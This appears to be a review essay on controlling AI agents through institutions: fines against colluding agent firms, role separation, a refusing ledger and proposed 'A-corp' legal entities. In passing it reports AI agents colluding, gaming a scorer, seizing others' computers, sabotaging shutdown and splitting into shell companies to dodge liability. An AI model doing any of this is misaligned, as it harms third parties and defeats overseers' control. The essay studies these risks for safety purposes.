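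In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) imposed rules on AI agents from outside. Two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two goods and tried to maximise profit. Each round, they chose how much of each good to produce, but they could not talk to each other. Both firms can gain by dividing the goods between them, which gives each a near-monopoly on one. Earlier research had found that language models do this without being told to collude.

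Some pairs had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. The rest operated under published rules, which a simple program rather than an AI model enforced. The program checked the public market figures for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. It recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter. Firms that returned to competing could earn relief from their fines.

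| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity (0 to 4) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.10 | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | $76,711 |
| Published rules with fines | 5.6% | 1.82 | $66,815 |

Each row covers 90 runs with three models in six pairings. The ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Fines reduced collusion in every pairing, but the software had to impose 427 of them, and 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one warning or penalty. The study's condition for deterrence is essentially Becker's, and it is much easier to meet when software monitors every sale than in corporations, where normal scrutiny exposes about one fraud in three.

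The 5.6 per cent figure may make the rules look more effective than they were. The researchers scored collusion by the same two measures the enforcement program monitored, market concentration and firm specialisation, so the firms might have learned to keep both low without competing much harder. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that drop. The firms also received a notice each round explaining their status and how to recover it, so the study cannot separate the effects of the fines and the notices.

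Enforcement may work less well if the agents have to do it themselves. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, SanctSim, in which agents could pay to punish one another. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to avoid the cost and free-ride on the group.

### Divided roles and restricted information

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) used a division of labour instead of fines. His system produces documents with seven agents, three of which write and check the drafts. The Composer drafts from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, and sends it back if the score is below 85. The other four agents deal with the user, route the work, manage the documents and shorten long histories.

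The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, so it cannot consult them whatever its instructions. This uses least privilege to enforce an organisational rule, and it is a stronger barrier than the one KPMG set up between colleagues who could still talk to each other. Information from the sources may still reach the Critic because, according to one description in the paper, it can open feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports on the sources.

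The system finished 69 per cent of 474 tasks. The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents (52 per cent) contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts, a relative gain of 79 per cent.

These figures do not show that dividing the roles made the documents better. A task normally finishes only when the score reaches 85, so any task that started lower had to show a gain to finish. Nobody outside the system checked the verdicts, and all the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, which may share blind spots. Waites calls the results observations rather than controlled experiments. He did not compare the system with a single agent, people supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper.

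In one case, the Composer had the impossible task of writing a literature review from search results that contained only titles, authors and snippets. Its first draft invented the themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. By the fourth draft, the Composer refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave this a passing score of 85. When OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks, they attacked another company. An approved way to report failure may therefore be a useful safeguard, though the Composer's instructions had also explicitly forbidden fabrication.

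### Separating the model from the rules

To find out whether good behaviour comes from the model or from the rules around it, researchers need to change one and hold the other fixed. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, ran both versions of this test in a simulated mining settlement. A ledger checks every attempted act against the settlement's true state, records the valid ones, and refuses the rest with a reason.

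The first experiment kept the agents the same and changed how a tribunal handled evidence when deciding why parts of a mine had collapsed. Under one new rule, each warning sign carried a record of the reading it had replaced, so a sudden change led to a closer inspection. In the 107 verdicts that concerned real sabotage, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75, while the other 28 cases stayed unexplained. No language model took part, so the improvement came from the better rules alone.

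The researchers then kept the ledger the same and changed the agents. They removed some of the agents' cognitive components, shut agents down in the middle of tasks, replaced them with a language model, and gave them false information. The amount of useful work changed greatly. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents made about 41 refused attempts per run, while the language model gave up after one to three. Agents that believed a report of a nonexistent load of ore made about 900 futile attempts per run, while agents set to distrust the source made none.

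The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts based on the lie. It never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a duty was complete in any run. So the rules controlled what could enter the record, while the amount of work done and effort wasted depended on the agents.

This ledger is closer to containment than to law, because it makes an invalid act impossible instead of punishing it. It also has access to the true state of its world, which few real institutions have. An accounts system, for example, can refuse to pay the same invoice twice, but it cannot check whether the supplier delivered the goods. Marsden and colleagues add that all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished a duty were true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. No agent was trying to get around the ledger either.

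### Why the results differ

These studies mostly used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. But the choice of model mattered most in GovSim, where only the agents' own judgement prevented overfishing, and less where software made the final decision. Fines reduced collusion in all six pairings, and the ledger rejected invalid acts from every kind of agent. The written ban left the model to decide whether to comply, and its effect varied between pairings.

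In all the studies with outside enforcement, the agents could not tamper with the enforcing software. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, spent days trying to fool their scorer, and the rules they made among themselves served that aim. Organisation makes a group of agents safer only if someone outside the group sets its purpose and the agents cannot tamper with the enforcement.

### Companies run by AI agents

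In a simulated market, fines fall on a firm with a name and an account, but outside a simulation it may be unclear which AI system did the harm or what it could lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, that could hold property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents would run it, and the people who owned it would have to disclose their ownership.

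Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat only acts authorised with that key as the A-corp's own. The AI in charge could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. A victim could then trace an act through the permissions to the A-corp and its human owner.

Tracing acts to owners needs little more than a registry and ordinary security software. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI agents directly, because owners cannot monitor every decision. For that, a penalty has to fall on a group of agents that share the same goals. They argue that A-corps would sort themselves into such groups:

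1. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would hold them through an A-corp.
2. Any agent with full control of the A-corp can spend everything it owns.
3. The AI in charge therefore has reason to share full control only with agents whose goals match its own.
4. If it chooses badly, the agents will spend the assets on conflicting goals, and the A-corp will run out of money and computing power.
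5. The A-corps that survive will each pursue a consistent set of goals, and they will avoid fines because fines take away what they need.

Selection plausibly favours consistent A-corps, since human companies whose managers pursue conflicting goals also tend to fail. But a consistent A-corp may still break the law. It will obey the law only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it, and competition will also favour A-corps that hide harm well. Selection acts only after an A-corp has failed, which is too late if the failure was a catastrophe.

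### Copies with the same goals

Copies of one model pose no special problem inside a single A-corp. A fine reduces the assets they share, whichever copy was at fault.

Copies that share goals but run separate A-corps are harder to deter. Suppose an A-corp with $20 million could gain $1 million from an action that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $15 million of harm. Its expected liability is $1.5 million, so it refrains. But its agents could set up a second A-corp with $500,000, run by copies with the same goals. The second A-corp can lose only its $500,000 and the $1 million gain, an expected loss of $150,000, so it goes ahead. Agents that can copy themselves can therefore create the judgment-proof problem on purpose.

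Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital. Those remedies may work if one person owns both A-corps, but they would do little if copies of a popular model ran A-corps for owners who had never met, because the registry would not show that the agents shared a goal.

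A penalty may also deter agents less if copies of them survive it. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that they were the only copy and would never run again.

A model might also copy its weights to a computer outside any A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare such a copy to DNA in a test tube, since it is harmless until somebody supplies the computing power to run it. However, agents can use computing power they do not own, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of machines at Hugging Face and OpenAI without paying for them. The argument from limited resources therefore holds only if computer owners keep intruders out and cloud companies refuse customers without an A-corp, which requires both containment and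 institutional control.

### Agents that do not value the assets

According to Arbel and colleagues, financial penalties can influence an agent that doesn't value money for its own sake, as long as it recognises that it will fail without resources. *Institutional AI* supports this for agents told to maximise profit, since they colluded less when collusion cost them money.

The argument is weaker for an agent that will finish its task before any court can act, or one that has already used up its resources. Recruiters in the Hugging Face attack sought out agents that had few resources left, but even one with a very large computing allowance gave up its run. The original agents in the mining settlement repeated futile actions hundreds of times because nothing in their design made them respond to a refusal.

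In Rehm's experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise language-model agents' approval of a law that would remove them from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A court could hardly rely on the threat of dissolution if the threat's effect depended on a sentence in a prompt the court had never seen.

Even if the threat of seizure failed to deter AI agents, seizing an A-corp's assets would compensate victims and leave the agents with less money and computing power for further harm. The proposal is therefore more dependable for finding someone to sue and something to seize than for making AI agents obey the law.

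### From five agents to a million

Small simulations work well for testing whether a rule has an effect, because researchers can run the same group with and without it. Marsden and colleagues could attribute 40 fewer false accusations to one rule, whereas nobody can rerun the American economy without the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. A simulation can also reveal a weak rule with little effort, as it did with the written ban on collusion.

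The experiments provide much less evidence about how often rare failures will happen. Even if 2,581 independent claims include no false ones, the true rate of false claims could be as high as about 0.12 per cent, or roughly 1,200 in a million. The claims in the mining settlement came from only 12 runs of one model, so they support an even weaker conclusion.

Suppose one agent in 5,000 will find a way round a rule. An experiment with 40 groups of five agents would have a 96 per cent chance of including no such agent. A deployment of 20,000 agents would very probably include at least one, and if the agents can communicate, it could pass the method on to others.

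The agents in these studies also had not been trained under the rules they faced. If a developer trained agents to make profits in a market with fixed limits, the agents might learn to collude while staying just below those limits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits encourage this and propose testing such rules by searching for loopholes.
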